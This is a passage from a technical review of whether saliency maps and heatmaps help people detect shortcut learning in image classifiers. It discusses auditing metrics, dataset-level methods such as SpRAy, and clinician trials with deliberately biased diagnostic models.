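The false alarm scores show that, with dogs, maps from the sound model resembled the tag about as closely as maps from the faulty model did. With the plain gradient, they resembled it slightly more (0.76 against 0.71). Even a tester who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. With hands, the faulty model's maps were closer to the tag by 0.09 to 0.21, so they gave some evidence.

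Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same weakness in a larger experiment with images of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the images, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

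The maps barely reflected this. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, but whether the watermark had gone with one class in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, and they gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

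Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP but not Grad-CAM. Their watermark was also a weaker fault than the tag, since a fifth of the cats had it and a fifth of the dogs lacked it. This weaker fault would make any effect of training on the maps harder to find.

Some methods may raise fewer false alarms. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark corner to some of the images with the disease, varying the share from 0 to 100%. Guided Backpropagation marked these signals about as strongly whether or not the network relied on them. SHAP did very well with the tag but poorly with the bright lines, possibly because it scores whole regions of the image and a small tag fits inside one region. Attri-Net, a classifier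 that builds its maps first and computes its diagnosis from them, gave the most balanced results. Sun and colleagues did not test the maps on people, but call for such a test.

A tester who already suspects the tag can paste it onto X-rays and see whether the model's answers change, which is a more direct check than any of these maps. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to establish which models were faulty. Saliency maps would therefore be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects, because a tester wouldn't know what to paste.

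### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers. Fifty-one were machine learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the field, and 99 had limited familiarity or none. The researchers randomly told some participants that the model might rely on spurious signals and left the others "blinded". Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the 2020 study.

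| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result; the researchers compared the mean rating for each explanation with the mean for no explanation.

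Only the group that used TCAV and had been warned of a possible spurious signal rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only explanation tested that worked, and that it worked only for people who had received the warning.

That conclusion fits if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty model. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could not confidently act on it. But the explanations did have an effect. Among people without the warning, those who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a 4, the same as the sound one, while those who saw any of the three explanations gave it a 3. Influential examples seem to have made people more cautious in general, because the sound model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model still got a 4.

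This is the blinded follow-up that Müller cites. Unlike the 2020 study, it has a no-map baseline, so the shift is better evidence that the maps made people more cautious about the faulty model.

The result for informed TCAV users is also ambiguous. Their median rating of the faulty model was one point lower than that of uninformed TCAV users, but so was their median rating of the sound model, which left a one-point gap between the models in both groups. The warning may have made them stricter about every model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, because two groups can show the same one-point gap even when their full sets of answers differ greatly.

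The warning changed neither median with SmoothGrad. A tester who knows there may be a spurious signal still has to find it in the maps, and SmoothGrad often marks visible objects whether or not the model uses them. A TCAV display, by contrast, lists concepts by name, so a reader who sees "tag" with a high score doesn't have to infer anything from a bright patch.

### How different the maps were

Adebayo and colleagues also take their CCM scores as evidence that saliency maps can't reveal an unknown tag. This makes sense for Guided Backpropagation, because its maps of clean images from faulty and sound models had a moderate to high similarity of 0.64 to 0.75.

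The gradient methods, however, had CCM scores of 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag and 0.22 to 0.38 for the blur. On the paper's scale, nearly all of these scores indicate weak similarity, and the highest are just above that range. Maps from faulty and sound models therefore looked different even on images without the signal, as they should for a good method by the definition of CCM.

The maps may have looked different for reasons unrelated to the fault. Two fault-free networks trained from different random weights will also give somewhat different maps, and noise in gradient maps lowers SSIM for any pair. The study does not report how similar the maps of two fault-free models are, so readers cannot interpret its CCM of 0.37.

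Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply this comparison for ImageNet networks. They trained 12 sound networks that differed only in their random seed. Let $z$ be the map of a suspect network on an image, $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ the maps of the sound networks on the same image, and $d$ a distance that approximates how different two pictures look to people. Their anomaly score is

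$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i) \text{ over the 12 sound networks}}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_k) \text{ over all pairs of sound networks}}$$

A score well above 1 means the suspect network's map differs from the sound networks' maps more than those maps differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary test images and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded that of every sound network.

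| Networks detected | Class number printed in the corner of training images | Hidden trigger that changes the answer | A class missing from training | Blurred faces in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The printed number is a spurious signal much like the hospital tag. None of the 50 test images contained it, but Integrated Gradients maps still revealed all four networks that had been trained with it. So maps of clean images can contain evidence of a fault that nobody has named, at least for some methods and some faults. The same method failed to reveal five of the six networks with a hidden trigger, and no method revealed the missing classes or the blurred faces.

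Denain and Steinhardt designed this test to be easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. Real models also differ in architecture and training settings, which would make the normal variation larger and a fault harder to detect. They also point out that sound reference models are often unavailable. The engineer with the arthritis network has no sound version to compare it with, and if one existed, the hospital would presumably use it instead.

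### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that CCM and the related measures are hard to interpret, and they demonstrate this with artificial maps. For a task with hearts and ovals, they drew ideal maps, which marked a stripe for the faulty model and the shape for the sound one, and random maps of pure noise. CCM was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

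These scores are far higher than the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between random images, probably because of the small constant $c$ in the SSIM formula. If the values within two maps vary only a little, $c$ outweighs the variances and the covariance, and the score moves towards 1 whatever the maps show. The scale of the map values can therefore change the result, so CCM values from the two papers are not comparable.

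Cardozo and colleagues replaced SSIM with a second neural network that classifies a single map as coming from a faulty or a sound model. For each kind of signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models from different starting weights. They trained the second network on maps from 70 faulty and 70 sound models, then tested it on maps of new images from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), where guessing gives 0.5.

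The name comes from information theory. If the second network were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when faulty and sound models produce exactly the same range of maps and 1 when the two ranges never overlap. The trained networks were rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

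EDS worked as intended on the artificial maps, where it was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the random ones. The next test used real Integrated Gradients maps on two collections of computer-drawn images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a coloured room). The signal accompanied one class of shape and was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

| | dSprites: all images | dSprites: clean images of other classes | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: clean images of other classes |
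|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Clean images of other classes are the most surprising case, because they contain no signal and show shapes that never appeared with it in training. The second network still nearly always classified the model correctly as faulty or not from a single 3dshapes map. The CCM for the same maps was 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale.

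Cardozo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps contain a great deal of information about unknown faults, and that much of it is invisible to people. The fault in their test was unknown to the second network only in that it was never given a description of the stripe. It had been trained on maps from 70 models with the same fault, so its score doesn't show that it would recognise a model with a different fault, which is closer to the engineer's problem. It may also have relied on some other trace of training on altered images, since any consistent difference between the two groups of models would let it tell them apart.

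### Small differences in many pixels

A classifier can find a difference that no viewer could see, because it can add up tiny shifts across a whole map. Suppose that a fault shifts each of a map's 10,000 pixels by a twentieth of the amount by which that pixel normally varies from map to map. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who judged by one pixel would have a discrimination $d'$ of 0.05 and be right 51% of the time. If the pixels varied independently, combining all of them would give

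$$d'_{\text{all}} = 0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$$

which corresponds to about 99% accuracy. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but the principle holds. To a person, every pixel of such a map looks normal, and so does the whole.

Adding up the shifts also requires knowing their direction. The second network learned this from maps labelled as coming from faulty or sound models. A person looking at one model's maps has no labels and has to recognise the fault from general knowledge. That can work when the map marks something that obviously shouldn't matter. Cardozo and colleagues see no such clue in the 3dshapes maps of clean images, though they did not ask people to try.

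One response is to build the missing twin and make the comparison statistically. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this for faults that people can't see in an image or paste onto one. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do, and a network for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease may use sex as a shortcut.

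The OSCAR method compares the suspect network with two others. One, the baseline, learns the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes. The other learns to predict sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average importance in each network's saliency maps, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. If the suspect network's ranking still correlates with the sex predictor's after accounting for the baseline's ranking, the suspect network is probably using features related to sex. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, this correlation changed with how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data.

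With OSCAR, people don't have to see the fault in a map, but they still have to suspect a particular shortcut. Both comparison networks need training data that records the patients' sex, and someone must first think of sex as a possible shortcut. The engineer with the arthritis network would likewise have to think of the tag before using OSCAR to check for it.

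## Searching a whole dataset of maps for faults

An engineer without a sound version of the model can still compare the model's maps with each other. If nearly every map of a knee X-ray marks the joint, the few that mark a corner stand out, even to someone who never suspected that the model was using a hospital tag. But the engineer has to see enough maps to know what is normal for the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that examining maps one prediction at a time can't establish that a model consistently avoids spurious signals.

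### How many maps it takes to meet a fault

Suppose that a fault shows in the maps of a share $p$ of the images. Each random map misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ random maps include at least one faulty map is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of maps that show the fault | Chance of meeting it in 100 maps | Maps needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
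| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

For rare faults, the last column is roughly $3/p$.

Some faults are easy to find. The network that told huskies from wolves by the snow consistently relied on the background, so many people could recognise the fault from 15 maps. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, studied networks that detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. A single map was enough to reveal a labelling bias that affected the whole dataset, or an artificial mark associated with one class. When they left dead tissue out of the training images, they needed a few maps to see the effect, and those maps had to come from images with dead tissue. They already knew about each bias, so someone who didn't would probably need more maps.

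Faults that affect only one class take much longer to find. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with an engineer whose classifier has more than 4,000 classes. Finding a fault in a fifth of one class's images takes 14 maps from that class, but an engineer who doesn't know which class is affected needs 14 from every class. For 4,000 classes, that is 56,000 maps, or about 78 hours at five seconds a map. The interviewed engineer looks at only a few major classes.

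### Eight real faults and 99 false alarms

A viewer can also miss the fault in a faulty map or flag a sound one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 maps show a fault, and a viewer flags 80% of the faulty maps and 10% of the sound ones. The viewer then flags 8 faulty maps and 99 sound ones, so only about one flag in 13 is correct.

These invented numbers are optimistic. They correspond to a discrimination $d'$ of 2.12, whereas people with Grad-CAM maps reached about 1.47 when they judged labels of everyday photographs. That task was different, but the result gives little reason to expect people to do better here.

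The number of flags doesn't reveal the fault either, because the faulty model gets 107 and a completely sound model would get about 100 from the same viewer, give or take nine or ten by chance. To find the fault, the viewer has to notice that eight of the flagged maps highlight the same corner. A viewer going through the maps in order would have to remember that corner from map 60 when it appears again at map 170.

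When the fault is common, a much larger share of the flags are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 maps are faulty, the same viewer raises 160 correct flags and 80 false ones.

### How developers look through maps

The five engineers in the interviews valued saliency maps but found searching through them exhausting. One wanted to check the map for every image, but usually checked only images from a class the model got wrong, "or even fewer". Another said that judging a model by a few examples was often "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether a handful of bad maps showed a real pattern or noise. A third wanted a measure of how much the cases they found mattered across the whole dataset.

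Checking the model's mistakes first saves time, but it can miss a spurious signal, which often leads to correct predictions on the images at hand. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine learning practitioners face this problem. Each spent an hour with a classifier for ten bird species and had to decide whether it was ready for use.

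The researchers had planted several faults by choosing which photographs to train the model on. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model did badly on the yellow females. The model had also learned to use water to identify hooded mergansers.

Participants could open any cell of a table of right and wrong predictions to see the photographs with their SmoothGrad maps. They could also read a summary in words. To make it, crowd workers had named what the maps marked, such as "cactus" or "wing", and software had counted how often each word appeared with each prediction.

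Participants scored 3.5 points on average, with one point for a fault and a suitable remedy and half a point for a fault alone. This average excludes three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults and whose approach to debugging did not fit the tool. Participants did not think of faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them, although some found one by chance while investigating a mistake. They could do this because the display placed correctly classified photographs beside the misclassified ones.

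Some participants drew a conclusion from very few images, did not check it on others, and proposed the wrong remedy. One participant decided early on that the model relied too much on colour and confirmed the idea on several species, but did not work out which colours caused trouble or look for other faults. This one case doesn't show that developers generally stop at the first fault they find.

Participants also misread maps when they compared correctly classified photographs with misclassified ones. They assumed that the features marked in the first group were sensible and that those marked in the second were not. The first assumption was wrong for the cactus, because some features marked in correctly classified photographs were not sensible.

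When a mistake was rare, participants had almost nothing to compare. For example, the model misclassified a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants, both experienced in computer vision, suggested a plausible cause, and the others said they needed more examples.

The summary in words helped some participants look beyond individual images. Five used it to judge the model's features and quickly saw that "cactus" and "water" were suspicious in a bird classifier. But it also misled people who picked out an interesting word that applied to very few images. Balayn and colleagues had no group that worked without the summary, so they could not measure how many faults it helped people find.

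### Choosing a few varied examples

If people will look at only a few explanations, software can choose which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called submodular pick, alongside LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It starts from a table $W$ with a row for each document and a column for each word, where $W_{ij}$ is how much word $j$ mattered to the prediction for document $i$. Each word gets an overall importance $I_j$, and a set $V$ of documents gets a coverage score $c(V)$:

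$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ appears in } V} I_j$$

The second sum counts each word once, even if several of the chosen explanations contain it. The algorithm repeatedly adds the document that raises the coverage most, until it has as many as the person is willing to read. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

A small invented example shows why the result is varied. Every word in it has a weight of 1 wherever it appears.

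| Document | Words that mattered | Coverage alone | Added after document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | – |
| 2 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 3 | Posting, church | 2.73 | 1 |
| 4 | faith, prayer | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm picks document 1 and then document 4. It skips document 2, which ties for the highest score when judged alone, because it adds nothing once the reader has seen document 1.

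The classifier trained on the original newsgroup posts had a real fault. It had learned to use "Posting" and "Host", which are parts of the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, nearly all of them from the atheism group.

Crowd workers compared this classifier with the one trained on cleaned posts, with 100 workers in each condition. Those who saw documents chosen by the submodular pick algorithm picked the better classifier much more often than those who saw randomly chosen documents. This held for both LIME and a simpler explanation method, so the choice of examples mattered separately from the way of explaining them.

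In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words they thought should not matter. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round and passed it on to new workers. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, it did much better on web pages about religion. It improved more when workers saw documents chosen by submodular pick, where they removed 200 words on average, than when they saw random documents, where they removed 157.

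Submodular pick is less suited to rare faults, because a word's importance grows with the number of documents it affects. If all weights are 1, a word that matters in 500 documents has an importance of about 22, and one that matters in 10 has an importance of about 3. If only six documents are picked, the rarer word may not appear in any of them.

To use submodular pick on images, a program would also have to match patches from different photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, for example, comparing the patches' colours, but did not develop the idea.

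### Grouping maps by where they are bright

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, avoids matching patches by comparing whole maps, place by place. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed it to find groups of images that a model handles in a similar way. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They applied it to one class at a time:

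1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the values in each cell.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the pattern of links to find how many separate groups there are, and assign each map to one.
5. Show the groups to a person.

The fourth step gives the method its name. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not. Put these numbers in a matrix $W$ (unrelated to the table of words above), put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and let $L = D - W$. If every map $i$ receives a number $v_i$, then

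$$v^\top L\, v = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero exactly when linked maps always have the same number. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero, so $L$ has two eigenvalues of zero. If a few links join the groups, the second-smallest eigenvalue is slightly above zero.

For example, if three maps mark a horse, three mark a corner, and each is linked to the other two of its kind, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

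### A tag on the horses and a border around the aeroplanes

The researchers tried SpRAy on two classifiers for a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that uses statistics of small image patches. On horses, their average precision was almost the same, at 81.6 out of 100 for the neural network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

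For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated the horse maps into four groups. The maps in one group marked the horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other parts of a riding event. The other two groups marked a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the picture "horse".

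The same analysis of the neural network's maps gave one large group, and so did an analysis of the photographs themselves. The groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps therefore reflected how that classifier worked, not just how the photographs looked.

But the researchers had already found the tag by looking at maps by hand. The fault was in a fifth of the images, so 14 random horse maps would very likely have included it. This example is therefore mainly a check that SpRAy can find a known fault.

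The aeroplane class is better evidence for SpRAy, because the method found a fault there that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain strips of sky at the top and bottom. SpRAy isolated a small group of maps that highlighted those strips.

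They then changed the strips of padding to test whether these affected the aeroplane score. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the score more than any other change they tried. Sky-blue strips raised the score on photographs without an aeroplane.

### Judgements that stay with the person

SpRAy doesn't need labelled maps from faulty models, unlike the classifier behind the Explainer Divergence Score, but it also doesn't identify which groups of maps show a fault. A person has to look at the maps that mark a corner, recognise a copyright tag, and know that it has nothing to do with horses. The hurdles are harder to judge, because they suggest a riding event but are not part of a horse. The person must also test whether the model depends on the marked feature, as the researchers did by removing the tag and changing the padding.

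Someone must also decide how many groups to look for. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls this decision critical, and when groups overlap heavily, no clear eigengap indicates the right number. For large collections, the same work uses the eigenvalues to rank the classes, so that a person can start with those whose maps separate most clearly. In the original study, horses ranked first for the Fisher vector classifier, and aeroplanes ranked third for the neural network.

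The method can also miss faults because of how it forms groups. In a class of 1,000 images, each map gets links to about seven others. If only five maps show a fault, each of them must also have links to maps without the fault, so the five can't form a separate group. A tag whose position varies from picture to picture would also be hard to find, because the shrunken maps would be bright in different cells. Even the maps showing the horse tag ended up in two groups, depending on the shape of the photograph.

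With SpRAy, a person has a few groups to inspect instead of hundreds of maps. For brain scans, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also computes an average map for each group. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted the SpRAy groups themselves. To measure the benefit for other people, an experimenter could give some testers the groups and others randomly chosen maps, allow both the same amount of time, and count the faults each set of testers finds.

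### Sorting maps by the object they mark

*Shared Interest* (2022) scores how well the region highlighted in a saliency map agrees with the region a person marked as relevant, and lets analysts rank and group images by score. This can help them find maps that highlight the background. It is less useful for finding images where the model confuses two dog breeds, because the map may fit the dog perfectly even when the label is wrong.

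Sun and colleagues built a similar tool, DeepFuse, after their interviews. A separate network recognises 80 kinds of everyday object in the photographs, and DeepFuse groups the maps by the kinds of object they mark. The user says which objects are relevant to the task. The tool then suggests which maps are unreasonable, and the user can correct its suggestions one at a time or by group.

Twelve developers used it on a network that classified people in photographs as men or women. The researchers had put a green star in the top-left corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the 500 photographs that the developers examined, all the women had stars and none of the men did. The network classified 74% of photographs without stars correctly but only 43.8% of this set, where it misclassified 77.6% of the women.

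All 12 developers recognised the effect of the star, and they spent only about 25 minutes on average sorting the maps and correcting the marked regions. But half of the photographs had a star, so ten random photographs would have included at least one 99.9% of the time. The low accuracy was also a strong warning. No group searched for the fault without DeepFuse, and the developers might have found such a common and visible fault by scrolling through the photographs.

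The study did compare ways of repairing the network. Retraining with the developers' corrections to the maps gave an average accuracy of 83.0% on new photographs, compared with 79.0% for retraining without them and 47.6% for the original network. In these photographs too, only the women had stars. A retrained network could therefore have gained accuracy by learning that a star means a woman, which would replace one spurious signal with its opposite. The corrected networks' maps highlighted the person more often, which counts against this explanation, but a test on photographs without stars would have been more convincing.

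## Doctors diagnosing with heatmaps

Doctors usually can't retrain a faulty model as a developer can, and have to diagnose the patient using whatever the model shows. The task centres on an image, though doctors can often use symptoms and blood tests too. A heatmap might draw their attention to a sign of disease they had overlooked. It might also show that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, so that they know to ignore its advice.

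*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) describes a model that diagnoses the causes of respiratory failure. The model focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure, so it might do badly on patients who have heart failure but no pacemaker. The paper suggests that clinicians might recognise such shortcuts and discount the model's output. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

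### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused the respiratory failure. They judged each disease separately because a patient can have more than one.

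The clinicians started with two vignettes without AI, as a baseline. In the next six, a model rated the likelihood of each disease. Three of these used a standard model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that a ninth vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague instead. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps along with the model's ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

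The researchers trained one biased model to predict age from the X-ray, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age.

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
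| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out, which means they more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have.

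If the heatmaps had led clinicians to ignore the biased models completely, accuracy would have risen 11.3 points, back to the baseline. The difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even the top of that interval is less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost. The heatmaps may therefore have given some protection, but full protection is very unlikely.

The heatmaps don't seem to have increased over-reliance (accepting wrong predictions) either. The group with heatmaps did slightly better with both kinds of model, although the intervals overlap.

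Whether such a model helps overall depends on how many patients its bias affects. Suppose that it works like the standard model for everyone else. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses cancel when the bias affects a share $q$ of patients such that

$$2.9\,(1-q) = 11.3\,q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.20$. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives about 0.33. A hospital where the bias affected half of the patients would be better off without the model in either case. The gap between the two thresholds is uncertain, because it depends on the small differences between the groups.

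### Why the marked bones were not a warning

The researchers had expected the heatmaps to help clinicians spot the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they thought the explanations were obvious because the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The trial did not test why clinicians kept trusting the models.

A clinician has to know how to read a heatmap, and even then it shows only that the bones mattered to the model's prediction. To recognise the fault, the clinician has to work out that the model is estimating age from bone density and using that age to predict pneumonia.

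Doctors who find a real sign of disease in the region a heatmap marks will assume that the model used it, although the model may have used something irrelevant there, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*.

A biased model can still be right. An 85-year-old may well have pneumonia, so a heatmap that highlights the bones doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. It only gives the clinician a reason to disregard the model and decide from the other evidence, which is hard to do after seeing the model's high rating. Clinicians also saw only three vignettes from biased models, so they had little chance to notice that the heatmaps kept highlighting the same irrelevant areas.

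Specialists who read images all day might do better. The Hospitalist lists as a limitation that the trial studied clinicians who make treatment decisions, when others might understand the explanations better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on mammograms by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor attribution method can't have caused the failure.

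Doctors may not examine the heatmap closely when the AI gives bad advice. The review also cites an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

A follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested a more direct form of protection with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of respiratory failure. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". They also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden, because no real system would sort them perfectly. The filter was still unusually good, since the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses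 to build it.

For the diseases on which the model was unreliable, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed significantly more often to treat patients who needed treatment, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. Before starting, they had confirmed that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent.

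Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat respiratory failure may be more harmful than treating it unnecessarily. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference in harm.

### What a heatmap adds to a prediction

In the vignette trial, the standard model improved diagnoses with or without heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jin and colleagues separated the heatmap's contribution from the prediction's. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours called gliomas on 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well.

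| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

Showing doctors the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding the saliency map raised it by another 0.8 points, which was not significant. When the explanations led doctors to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Going by these figures, the maps seem to have rarely changed anyone's mind. If all 35 neurosurgeons graded all 25 scans, they gave 875 answers at each stage, and the 0.8-point gain is about seven more correct answers. If 69% of the changes were right and 31% were wrong, a net gain of seven requires about 18 changes, or one in every 50 answers. This rough estimate is consistent with most doctors having already decided from the scan and the prediction. Some of the changes may also have come from seeing the scan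 again in the last stage rather than from the map.

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading...* (Sayres et al., 2019) reports a study in which ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. When the doctors saw a deep learning model's grades with heatmaps, they were more accurate on patients who had the disease and less accurate on patients who did not, so an average over all patients can hide both effects.

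Heatmaps may make doctors more likely to diagnose disease, which would improve their accuracy on diseased eyes and reduce it on healthy ones. A heatmap usually marks something, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor who looks closely at the marked spot may find a speck that seems suspicious. Whether heatmaps help overall then depends on how many of the patients have the disease. In a screening programme where most people are healthy, a small loss of accuracy on healthy eyes can outweigh a larger gain on diseased ones.

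More detailed explanations can also make diagnoses worse. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with help from an AI. The simplest version gave only the AI's answer, while others added its confidence, a map of the tumour's location, or a more elaborate map with confidence scores. As the detail increased, clinicians became less accurate and found the explanations harder to understand, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly.

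### Naming the features of a mole

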